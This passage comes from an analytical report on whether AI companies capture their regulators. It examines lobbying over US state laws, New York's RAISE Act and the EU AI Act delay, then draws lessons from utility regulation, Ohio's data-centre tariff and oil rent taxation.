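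*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the first 12 competitive races decided. This is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the cryptocurrency groups spent far more, including over $64 million in Ohio. Some AI money was also on the winning side, as in Colorado, where Public First's network spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost his seat.

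The AI industry can still gain influence when its preferred candidates lose. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and the winners may remember who helped them. Other legislators may avoid writing AI bills for fear of being targeted as Bores was, an effect that election results don't measure. But the threat probably looks weaker now than it did in June. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres contributed to Democratic victories, and that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

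### Overriding state laws

The longest fight has been over federal pre-emption, in which Congress stops states from regulating a subject. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of the growing number of different state AI laws. Two months later, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws as part of the bill that became the 2025 tax law. Amodei argued publicly against the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Its supporters then failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

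In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. A president can't repeal a state's laws, so Birhane and colleagues overstate the order when they describe it as banning state regulation of AI. California's AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and in July Illinois adopted a law that goes further by requiring independent audits.

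The administration's pressure may have discouraged other states. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He then ran for the state senate, campaigning against the influence of AI money, and won.

Companies that wanted pre-emption therefore gained the president's support but not the law. Their influence may have helped win that support. Bloomberg Government notes that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, and that Andreessen advises Trump. But Trump has cut regulation in many industries and may have needed little persuading. The Senate vote is hard to reconcile with a captured Congress, since both the White House and some of the largest companies wanted fewer state laws.

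### New York's RAISE Act

The industry did better in New York. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and in November Leading the Future named Bores as its first target.

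Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must still report serious incidents, and sooner than in California. The act also creates a state office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version while continuing to ask for a federal law.

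The smaller fine probably matters less than the missing ban on release. With quarterly revenue of $17 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and $10 million in under 90 minutes, so neither fine would have deterred it much. A ban could have stopped it from selling its most profitable product.

New York's RAISE Act is one of the stronger possible examples of capture in AI policy. The industry opposed specific provisions, and Governor Hochul obtained changes that removed or weakened them. She said that two large technology states should share a standard, which does have a public benefit. Someone who thinks the original bill would have delayed useful models for little gain in safety could also see the amendments as an improvement. If this was capture, it was weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because New York still regulates frontier AI more than it did before.

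### The European delay

European companies have tried to loosen the AI Act since before the EU adopted it. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had pushed for higher compute thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and for a broad exemption for open-source models. Birhane and colleagues mention that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French developer Mistral. They also cite a report that successive drafts of the code of practice for general-purpose models became weaker, until protections for human rights were optional.

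In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the European Commission to pause the main requirements of the EU's AI Act for two years. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, would have until August 2028. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to the delay in May 2026.

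The companies had asked for a 24-month delay and got up to 16 months, for only some duties. The delay did not affect the rules for developers of general-purpose models, which had already taken effect in August 2025. Most of the benefit goes to businesses that make or use high-risk systems, many of them European companies with a small share of any AI market. The five frontier developers gained less than one would expect if the largest firms had captured policy.

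Birhane and colleagues say the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's position when it moved toward simpler rules. The delay also had a practical cause, because the European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies would use to comply. The American government had also been pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules. The companies had asked for a pause of fixed length, so these causes would be easier to tell apart if the Commission had tied the delay strictly to the completion of the standards.

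### Weak rules or heavy rules?

People who worry about capture disagree about what kind of rules a captured government would write. Some expect companies to seek weak rules or none, because complying with rules costs money. Others follow Stigler and expect the leading companies to seek rules that newcomers can't afford to follow.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules. They described exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and laws that put duties on the businesses that use AI models rather than on the developers. The attempt at pre-emption, the lower fines in New York and the European delay all fit this account.

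The idea that incumbents want heavy rules became popular in 2023, after Altman suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable models. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more generally that a central AI regulator would invite capture by other groups as well as AI developers. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies might use it to protect themselves from competition. For example, a regulator influenced by lawyers might forbid chatbots to give legal advice, which would hurt both large and small AI companies.

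Whether heavy rules protect incumbents depends on whom they cover. Suppose complying with a law costs $10 million a year. That is 0.025 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $40 billion, but five times the revenue of a start-up that earns $2 million. A licence that every developer needed would therefore protect the leaders. But the revenue thresholds in California and New York exempt the start-up from the main duties, so the burden falls on the incumbents, which is the reverse of what Stigler's theory predicts.

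Restrictions on open-weight models would be better evidence for the theory, because free models of nearly the same quality compete directly with the leading companies' products. But so far, the US government's system for reviewing models before release covers only closed models.

An accusation of capture can itself be a lobbying tactic. A company that opposes a licensing rule will sound less selfish if it says the rule would entrench its larger rivals. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz. A company that uses this tactic may still be right about the rule, but its argument needs evidence about who would bear the costs.

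### Divided companies and hostile governments

The strongest evidence against capture by the industry as a whole is that its leading companies oppose one another. OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills in Illinois in spring 2026, as Munis describes. OpenAI's bill would have protected frontier developers from liability even if their models killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's would have required developers to publish safety plans and created a system for reporting dangerous incidents. Such disagreements let legislators hear the case for regulation from a company that understands the technology.

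Anthropic may have commercial reasons for its position. It began publishing its own safety policy in 2023, so a law requiring one costs it little and may cost a less prepared rival more. But the laws it supports also expose it to fines and inspections. The companies may also not stay divided. If they agreed on a position, they could stop spending money against each other, and their combined influence would grow even if their budgets fell.

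Governments have also adopted laws that much of the industry opposed. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024 despite years of lobbying. New York enacted a weakened version of its act, and Illinois passed its law while the White House was campaigning against state regulation. Each of these laws imposes heavier requirements on the largest developers than on anyone else. A captured government might pass a mild law to prevent a stricter one, but it would have little reason to make incumbents pay for audits that smaller competitors avoid.

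The American government has hurt individual companies too. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 interrupted its business worldwide, and the Federal Trade Commission has since demanded records from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither action proves that officials are independent of the whole industry, since a measure that harms one company can help its competitors. But the Commerce Department would hardly have treated Anthropic this way if the company's growing lobbying budget had bought it control over policy.

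Officials with this much power over companies can also attract money without being captured. Bloomberg Government reports that technology executives have donated millions of dollars to Trump's reconstruction of the East Wing of the White House. A list of donations doesn't show whether the executives are buying influence or trying to protect their companies. An executive who has seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's best products with a letter could reasonably regard a donation as protection. In that case, government would be influencing business, as in Yakovlev's business capture.

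## What does utility regulation show about governing dominant firms?

American states have regulated electricity and telephone monopolies for more than a century. Their record suggests that a government can hold a dominant firm to useful terms, especially when it can compare the firm with others and when the firm has organised opponents. The record gives little support for controlling the price of AI models, which change much faster than electricity. Utility rules fit cloud computing better, and they fit the supply of power to data centres best. Ohio has already imposed terms on that supply that some of the largest AI companies opposed.

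### The bargain

A utility regulator gives one company the exclusive right to serve an area. In return, the company accepts controlled prices and must serve everyone there who asks. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman use American railways to explain why the right is exclusive. The railways built competing tracks at great cost, cut prices until many went bankrupt or merged, and left abandoned lines behind.

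The exclusive right also lets a utility fund its duty to serve. Suppose it costs $40 a month to supply electricity to a city household and $100 to a rural one, and four-fifths of households are in the city. A single price of $52 covers the total cost. If a competitor could offer city households $45, they would switch, and the original company could no longer afford to serve rural households at $52.

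Regulators traditionally set prices with a formula:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × capital base).

The capital base is the value of the company's equipment that customers have not yet paid for through depreciation. A company with operating costs of $400 million, depreciation of $100 million, a capital base of $2 billion and an allowed return of 9 percent may collect $680 million a year. If it sells 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, its average price is 13.6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

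### How the formula changes spending

The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that this formula can encourage a company to use too much capital. Suppose investors would accept a return of 7 percent, and the regulator allows 9 percent. The company can spend $8 million a year repairing an old substation, or $100 million replacing it with one that lasts 20 years. The new one costs $12 million in its first year ($5 million of depreciation and $7 million for investors), so repairs are cheaper.

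But the company makes no profit on repairs, because the formula only covers their cost. On the new substation it collects $14 million and gains $2 million. Customers pay $6 million more than necessary, and $4 million of that is wasted.

The incentive disappears if the allowed return is no higher than investors require. Regulators can also refuse to let a company charge for unnecessary equipment. Studies of the effect have had mixed results. Still, a utility earns more by building more, which matters when a new kind of customer wants a lot of power. Howland (2026) reports in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* that American Electric Power (AEP), which owns utilities in several states, had signed contracts with large customers for 84 gigawatts. That demand may well justify the investment, but AEP would also have a financial reason to believe an optimistic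 forecast.

Price caps are an attempt to fix this. Britain adopted one for British Telecom when it privatised the company in 1984, on the advice of the economist Stephen Littlechild. The regulator lets prices rise each year by inflation minus a set percentage, usually for about five years, whatever the company spends. If inflation is 3 percent and the set percentage is 2, prices can rise by about 1 percent.

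Under a five-year price cap, a company that finds a way to save $20 million a year in the first year keeps $100 million before the regulator resets the price. If it finds the saving in the fifth year, it keeps only $20 million, so it may prefer to wait until after the review. It can also save money by postponing repairs or answering fewer calls, so a regulator that caps prices has to control quality too.

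### What the regulator doesn't know

Both methods require the regulator to know what an efficient company would spend. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole made this problem central to the theory of regulation, most fully in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993). Suppose a company knows whether it can provide a service for $60 million or needs $100 million, but the regulator doesn't. If the regulator pays $60 million, a high-cost company will have to stop providing the service. If the regulator repays whatever the company spends, a low-cost company can spend the extra $40 million on unneeded staff and nicer offices.

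Laffont and Tirole's solution is to let the company choose between having its costs repaid and receiving a fixed payment, from which it keeps whatever it saves. Suppose the fixed payment is $80 million and those comforts are worth $20 million to the low-cost company's managers. A high-cost company would lose money on the fixed payment, so it chooses repayment. A low-cost company does at least as well with the fixed payment, and offering slightly more would persuade it to accept. Customers then pay about $80 million instead of $100 million, and the company keeps $20 million because only it knew that it could operate at low cost.

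In a 1991 article, Laffont and Tirole used the same reasoning to explain capture. If the regulator's staff discovered that the company's costs were low, the regulator could pay it just $60 million. The company would spend up to $20 million to keep the staff quiet, perhaps by offering them jobs. A government that fears this can choose contracts under which the company gains less by hiding low costs, but those contracts also give the company less reason to cut costs.

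Regulators can reduce the problem by comparing several companies. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), Andrei Shleifer proposed that a regulator should base each company's price on the costs of similar companies elsewhere.

| Company | Own cost | Allowed price (average cost of the other two) | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 65 | −15 |

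If A lets its costs rise to 70, its allowed price stays at 75 and its profit falls to 5. A can't make its customers pay for its waste, even though no other company competes for them. The method is fair only if the companies face similar conditions. C's costs, for example, may be high because its customers live in the mountains.

The companies could also defeat it by acting together. If all three let their costs rise by 10, their prices also rise by 10 and none loses money. Three companies could reach such an understanding much more easily than twenty. If there is only one company, the regulator has no others to compare it with.

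The government privatised the ten large regional water companies in England and Wales in 1989. They didn't compete for household customers, but the law still requires the competition authority to consider whether a merger between water companies would damage the regulator's ability to compare them. A merger can therefore make every remaining company harder to regulate, even if it looks harmless to customers.

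This limits the argument that concentration helps regulators, because going from five companies to one saves little inspection work and leaves the regulator with no other company for comparison. A regulator could compare what several AI developers spend on safety tests or how often their agents misbehave. If there were only one developer, it could say that its accident rate was as low as anyone could achieve, and nobody outside the company could easily disprove it.

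### Did regulation lower prices?

In *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared early twentieth-century electricity prices in American states with and without regulatory commissions. After allowing for factors such as fuel costs, hydroelectric power and city size, they found no clear effect of regulation on prices.

Sam Peltzman, reviewing Stigler's work in 1993, argued that its estimates of regulation's effect left room for a meaningful fall in prices. For example, an estimate that regulation lowered prices by 5 percent, give or take 10 points, would be as consistent with a 10 percent fall as with no change.

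Gregg Jarrell's 1978 research found that the states that introduced regulation first already had lower prices and profits than the others, and that both rose after regulation began. Jarrell concluded that companies facing strong competition had wanted regulation to protect them from it. Comparing states only after regulation began could miss this, because prices in the states that regulated first might rise and still be no higher than elsewhere.

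How a state chooses its regulators may also matter. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2003) compared the dozen or so states where voters elect utility commissioners with the states where politicians appoint them. Electricity prices were lower where voters elected them. Besley and Coate argue that few people choose a governor because of electricity prices, so a governor can appoint someone the industry likes without losing many votes, while a candidate for utility commissioner has little else to campaign on.

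Lower prices are not always better, since an elected regulator may keep them too low to pay for maintenance. Elections might also do less to discipline an AI safety regulator than a utility regulator, because voters see their electricity bill every month but can't see a small increase in the chance of a serious accident.

### The FirstEnergy case

In the best-known recent case of utility corruption, the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy secretly gave $60 million to a political operation. Federal prosecutors said the money helped elect allies of Larry Householder and make him speaker of the state house in January 2019, according to Fortune (2024). It then helped pass House Bill 6, which contained a $1 billion rescue of two ageing nuclear plants affiliated with the company. About $38 million went on a campaign to stop voters from repealing the law.

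The company also paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo shortly before the governor appointed him to lead the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), the agency that regulates it. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse two former executives of arranging the payment in exchange for favours. A jury deadlocked in March 2026, and a grand jury indicted both men again in June. Randazzo died while facing charges, and Householder is serving a 20-year sentence.

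The company's conduct is less in doubt. FirstEnergy admitted conspiring to pay public officials and agreed to a $230 million penalty (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement*). In November 2025, PUCO found that FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities had broken state law and ordered them to pay $250.7 million (PUCO, 2025). The commission later approved a settlement that returned $249 million to customers (News 5 Cleveland, *FirstEnergy to pay $249M to customers in HB 6 settlement*).

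These penalties were probably too small to deter another company. Legislators repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021, so FirstEnergy and its affiliate lost about $539 million on the scheme: $60 million to carry it out and $479 million in penalties and refunds. If nobody had exposed it, they would have gained $940 million. On those figures, the scheme would have been profitable on average unless the chance of exposure was above 64 percent. The calculation leaves out prison sentences, which deter individuals but can't be imposed on a company.

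Part of the problem was that FirstEnergy owned both regulated and unregulated businesses. Ohio Environmental Council's *OEC Statement on PUCO $250 million penalty against First Energy* (2025) quotes the commission's finding that the utilities used customers' money to subsidise an unregulated affiliate that generated power. A regulated cloud business could likewise use its customers' money to subsidise a model developer under the same ownership.

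Electing the regulator would not have prevented this scheme, since much of the money went to elected legislators. The case shows that a company that has lost much of its freedom to set prices can still have the money, and a strong reason, to corrupt the people who set them, though one case does not show how common such corruption is.

### The controls on AT&T

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century, is a better example for supporters of regulation. The government sued it in 1949 to separate it from Western Electric, which made its equipment. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T for military work, argued against a separation. In the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents royalty-free and stay out of businesses other than regulated communications.

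Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that free access to AT&T's patents increased the number of inventions building on them by more than a tenth, with much of the increase coming from small and young companies. There was no increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T could still keep competitors out, because the patents were little use to companies that had nobody to sell to.

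The telephone regulator had often helped AT&T to exclude rivals. In 1955 it supported the company's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece for privacy, and a court had to overrule the decision. The regulator did not broadly allow customers to attach other companies' devices to the network until 1968. AT&T's history is therefore much stronger evidence for rules that open a dominant firm's technology and network to others than for letting a regulator decide which products customers may use.

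### Proposals to treat AI as a utility

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to apply several of these rules to AI. The strictest is separation, which forbids a company to operate in two layers. A 1906 law stopped American railways from carrying goods they had an interest in, so that they couldn't favour their own coal over a competitor's. The equivalent for AI would stop cloud companies from developing models or selling applications, so Google would have to separate its cloud business from its models.

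Under a milder rule, non-discrimination, a company can stay integrated but must publish its prices and offer outsiders the same terms as its own divisions. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider this rule for cloud services, data and models, and for chips while they are scarce. They accept that it is harder to enforce than separation. An inspector can see whether a cloud company owns a model developer, but may struggle to tell whether it gave that developer faster service during a shortage. Customers who notice may also be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on.

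They also propose rules that make it easier to change supplier. Telephone companies have to let customers keep their numbers when they switch. Similarly, AI companies could have to accept requests in a common format, so that a business could change models without rewriting its software. Regulators could also control prices directly, or require licences to ensure that models are safe.

Finally, the government could sell computing power itself. A public option would limit what private companies could charge, and the government would learn what the service costs, which would help with the problem Laffont and Tirole described. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a public programme that only buys capacity from the largest cloud companies would strengthen those companies.

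They want these rules early because officials who wait until they understand a technology may find that its companies have become powerful enough to block regulation, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. They think the layers of the AI industry are already stable enough to regulate, even though its products change quickly.

### Would regulation slow innovation?

Goldstein and Salib think price and quality control would be a disaster for AI. They describe a utility model in which the government accepts a dominant firm and decides what it should provide, either by setting standards or by choosing between companies' promises. Deciding this requires knowing which improvements are worth pursuing. Leading researchers disagree deeply about that, so Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

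Under the formula for allowed revenue, a regulator could treat a $1 billion training run as part of the capital base. If the run failed, the regulator would have to make customers pay for a useless model or make investors bear the whole loss. Investors who bear the losses but can earn no more than 9 percent on a success would not fund risky research.

A price cap would also be hard to set. Suppose a developer charges 12 cents for a task that costs it 10, and the regulator orders it to halve the price within a year. If its cost falls ninefold in that year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's range, the task will cost 1.1 cents and the company can keep 4.9 of every 6 cents it charges. But rivals would probably undercut it, and then the cap would have no effect.

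Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the present market may also hold back innovation. Investors avoid start-ups that compete with a dominant platform's products, because the platform can copy them or raise the price of what they need. Narechania and Sitaraman credit separation and non-discrimination rules for internet access with helping internet applications grow quickly, since a new company didn't need a network owner's permission.

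The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Goldstein and Salib object mainly to managed monopoly, and they accept that the proposals to increase competition fit their own reasoning. They doubt that a public developer could compete when Meta reportedly offers engineers pay packages worth $100 million, but they would support one with a goal that private companies were unlikely to pursue. Their analysis covers only models, and they acknowledge that chips and cloud services look more concentrated. Their objection is therefore strong against price controls on models but has little bearing on a rule requiring Amazon to treat its cloud customers equally.

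### Which layers resemble a utility?

Utility regulation works best when the product changes slowly, the regulator can measure its quality, and customers have nowhere else to go. Electricity meets all three conditions. AI models fail the first two and only partly meet the third, because customers can switch to open-weight models a few months behind the frontier. Safety standards can apply to AI developers even if they don't resemble utilities. Aircraft makers compete with one another, and regulators must still approve their designs.

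Cloud computing is closer to a utility. Renting a processor for an hour is a fairly standard service, and customers who have stored their data with one provider find it expensive to leave. Amazon's cloud margin of 39 percent also leaves room for lower prices. But processors become outdated much faster than power lines. Suppose a regulated provider buys $100 million of processors and depreciates them evenly over five years. After two years, $60 million is still in its capital base, although newer chips may do several times as much work for the same electricity. The provider earns its 9 percent return on the old processors' remaining value as long as it keeps them, and customers lose the benefit of newer ones. Rules requiring equal treatment and easier switching avoid this problem because they let the market set prices.

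In chips, price control could discourage companies from building new factories during a shortage. Lower prices would also increase demand when chips are already scarce, so somebody would have to decide who gets them. A non-discrimination rule could help small buyers during the shortage. The American government could apply one to Nvidia fairly easily, but it would have more difficulty with TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan. In applications, so many companies compete that a utility regulator would have little to do.

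### Ohio's data-centre tariff

AI companies are also customers of utilities, and they recently lost a dispute with one in Ohio. Tomich (2026) explains in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* that AEP Ohio, the state's largest electricity company, had stopped connecting new data centres because 50 customers had requested 30 gigawatts. It would have to build power lines years before it knew how much of that demand was real. Faivre and Cen warn that if data centres use less electricity than a utility expected, the utility can ask the regulator to let it recover the cost from other customers, whose bills then rise even though they use no more electricity.

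In October 2024, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and several energy companies proposed one settlement, and AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the state's consumer advocate proposed another. The commission adopted the second in July 2025 (PUCO, 2025). The first would have avoided singling out any industry, but the commission decided that data centres posed a different and larger risk than other customers, according to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. The consumer advocate, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, says in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the rejected settlement would have moved more of the cost to households.

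The resulting tariff requires new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. The law firm Vorys describes a build-up period of up to four years followed by at least eight years of service, with collateral from customers. Customers who leave early also pay fees.

Suppose a data centre reserves 100 megawatts at $10 a month for each kilowatt, but uses only 40 megawatts. If it paid only for what it used, its bill would be $400,000 a month. The 85 percent rule raises that to $850,000, and the other $450,000 no longer has to come from other customers.

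The rule also gives a company a reason to state its needs honestly, because exaggerating would cost it money. The regulator learns what a company knows from what it is willing to sign, much as in Laffont and Tirole's choice of contracts. When AEP Ohio asked for commitments, developers of about 13,000 megawatts would pay for an engineering study, but developers of only 5,642 megawatts would sign a contract, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

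Manufacturers dispute this success. Their association says the 30,000 megawatts was a claim for the media that AEP never used in its planning, and that the company hasn't reduced the forecasts it gives the regional grid operator. The tariff also came too late for many projects, because AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts, about two-thirds of the total, before the commission approved it.

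The utility has its own interest in the tariff. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) quotes AEP telling investors that minimum payments were helping increase its revenue. As Averch and Johnson would have expected, a company that earns a return on what it builds wants customers who must pay for it. The manufacturers have challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, where the consumer advocate filed a brief defending it in March 2026 (Scioto Post, 2026).

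The hyperscalers lost even though they were among the world's richest companies. They wanted something scarce that only the utility could supply, which put Ohio in a stronger position than a state that offers tax exemptions to attract them. They also faced organised opponents, including another large company. Six years before the ruling, Randazzo had led the commission that made it, so a regulator's past corruption does not necessarily determine how it behaves later.

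The commission has continued to add protections. Large customers in Ohio can buy electricity from independent suppliers and return to the utility's default service if prices rise. In August 2026, the commission ordered data centres to give 180 days' notice before returning and to pay the full cost of the energy bought for them (PUCO, 2026).

The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the tariff could drive data centres to other states. Some may have gone elsewhere, but Ohio is still attracting very large ones. Howland reports that AEP's new contracts in 2026 included a 10.4-gigawatt data centre in Ohio, about as much power as all of AEP Ohio's customers have used at peak times in recent years. If a project of that size used half its capacity under the terms in the example above, the minimum payment would spare other customers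 about $36 million a month. That protection would last only as long as the company could pay, so with one customer this large, the collateral may matter more than the 85 percent minimum.

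## What does oil show about taxing a few powerful companies?

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at a marginal rate of 78 percent, and they keep investing. The state shares the companies' losses as well as their gains, and the country had honest and capable institutions before it found oil. Without such institutions, a government that can live on taxes from a few companies may neglect its citizens. In Australia, three mining companies negotiated away most of a similar tax. AI would be harder to tax than oil, because companies can move models abroad and chips lose their value within a few years.

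### How governments gain the upper hand

Krugman defines oil rents in *Is America Suffering from the “Resource Curse”?* (2026) as the value of the oil minus the cost of producing it. All producers sell at roughly the same world price, but their costs differ enormously. If the most expensive oil the world needs costs $60 a barrel to produce, the price has to be about $60, and a field with costs of $15 earns a rent of $45 a barrel. The owner can't move the field to another country, so a tax on part of the $45 need not stop production.

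An oil company has the stronger bargaining position before it drills, because it can choose another country. Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) describes how the company loses this advantage once it has invested, a process known as the obsolescing bargain. Suppose a field costs 100 to develop and then earns 60 a year for three years, after running costs. No company would develop it if it expected a tax of 55 a year, because it would get back only 15 of the 100 it spent. But if the government imposes that tax after the field is developed, the company is still better off pumping for 5 a year than leaving with nothing.

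Norway used this power in the 1970s. It had attracted the first companies with ordinary corporate tax and a 10 percent royalty. In 1975, after the oil price had roughly quadrupled, it added a special tax of 25 percent, which it raised to 35 percent in 1980.

Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal argue in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* that the risk of a government changing the terms gives a foreign company an incentive to influence the host country's politics "by whatever means are at its disposal". A treaty that stops the government from changing the terms removes this risk. But if a few poor countries sign such treaties to attract investment, the others may have to follow, until all have signed and all are worse off. American states that bid against each other for data centres have a similar problem.

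The size of an investment may matter less than expected. *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments* found that investment size had no significant effect on how much of a local subsidiary governments let a foreign company own. The company's level of technology and competition from other multinationals did seem to matter.

### A tax that waits until the company breaks even

Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed the resource rent tax in 1975. Under this tax, a company keeps an account for each project, starting with the money it has spent. Each year it adds interest to the amount not yet recovered and subtracts what the project earned. It pays tax only after the project has earned back the spending and the interest. This table uses the same field as before, with 10 percent interest and a 40 percent tax.

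| Year | Balance after interest | Cash flow | New balance | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| 1 | −110 | 60 | −50 | 0 |
| 2 | −55 | 60 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 24 |

At 10 percent interest, the two tax payments are worth 19.7 at the time of the investment. The project's rent, valued the same way, is 49.2, so the government takes 40 percent of it. The simple cash-flow tax gives the same result by letting the company deduct the 100 immediately. Under the resource rent tax, the company deducts it later, with interest.

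The right interest rate is hard to choose. If investors need a 15 percent return and the law allows 10, the tax takes some of their normal return. If they need only 6, some of the rent goes untaxed.

Failed projects are a bigger problem. If the field in the example turns out to be dry, the company has a loss of 100 that grows every year, and it may never have income to deduct the loss from. *The Resource Rent Tax* (Ball and Bowers) therefore called the tax "a penalty on risk-taking" when Australia was planning to adopt it. *Optimal resource rent taxation when nations are credit constrained* (Lund 2015) agrees that the tax is neutral only if the government commits to paying its share of losses, in cash if necessary. Many countries can't or won't take that risk.

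A poorer government may prefer a royalty, which takes a fixed share of revenue as soon as production starts. A royalty is safer for the treasury, but companies must pay it even on a field that barely covers its costs. Fraser compared royalties with rent taxes in *The state of resource taxation in Australia* and concluded that, at least for Australia, the extra revenue from a rent tax was worth the extra uncertainty.

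### Norway

Norwegian oil companies pay ordinary corporate tax of 22 percent, then a special tax of 71.8 percent on the remaining profit. On a profit of 100, they pay 22 and then 56, or 78 in total. According to *Taxation and investment decisions*, the combined rate has been 78 percent since 1992, so companies have three decades of evidence that the government won't raise it whenever prices rise.

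Since 2022 the special tax has been a cash-flow tax, as Norskpetroleum's *The petroleum tax system* explains. A company whose income is too low to use its deductions can claim the special-tax value of its losses from the government. A newcomer that drills a dry well therefore gets the same help as an established producer. This avoids the main flaw of the resource rent tax.

The state also owns part of the industry. It holds direct stakes in dozens of fields, paying a share of the costs and receiving the same share of the income. It also owns 67 percent of Equinor, the largest Norwegian oil company. Norskpetroleum's *The government's revenues* gives an official estimate that the industry would bring the state 521 billion kroner in 2026, about 56 percent of it from taxes on profits and 42 percent from ownership. As a partner in so many fields, the state can probably judge companies' costs better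 than an outside auditor could, but ownership also gives it a financial reason to be lenient with the industry.

The money goes into a savings fund, which held around 19,800 billion kroner at the end of 2024. The government spends a small percentage of the fund each year. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports that the budget proposed for 2027 would use 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7 percent of the fund.

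This makes the budget much less sensitive to the companies. Estimated oil revenue for 2026 was about 135 billion kroner lower than for 2025. If the government spent oil money as it arrived, it would have had to find the full amount elsewhere. When it spends 2.7 percent of the fund each year, a deposit that is 135 billion smaller reduces annual spending by under 4 billion. A company that threatened to cut production would not create an immediate budget crisis, although it could still threaten jobs.

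### The American windfall tax

In 1980 the United States adopted a blunter tax on oil companies, the windfall profit tax. President Carter had begun to lift price controls on domestic oil in 1979, and Congress feared that companies would profit hugely from oil they had already found. The tax was part of the compromise over lifting the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* (2006) points out that it wasn't really a profit tax. A company paid a percentage of the difference between the market price and a base price that rose with inflation, whatever the oil had cost to produce.

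For most oil from older fields, the largest companies paid 70 percent of the difference between the selling price and a base price, which averaged $12.81 a barrel in 1980. At that year's average world price of $32.37, the tax was roughly $13.70 a barrel. By 1988 the world price had fallen to $13.25 and the base price had risen to $19.54, so the companies owed nothing on this oil under the tax.

The government had projected that the tax would raise $393 billion between 1980 and 1990, but it collected $80 billion. Companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income, so the government's net gain was about $38 billion, or 17 percent of the net amount it had projected. Most of the error came from assuming that oil prices would keep rising. A tax on AI chips could fall short in the same way if its revenue projection relied on prices from the 2026 shortage and supply then caught up.

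The tax also discouraged production because it ignored costs. It was capped at 90 percent of the profit on a barrel, but that still left companies little reason to pump expensive oil. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the tax reduced American output by 1.2 to 8.0 percent between 1980 and 1988.

Like the car dealers, small oil producers and landowners won concessions that much larger companies didn't get. Independent producers paid a lower rate, 50 percent, on oil from older fields. In 1981 Congress exempted oil from the independents' least productive wells and gave tax relief to landowners who received royalties.

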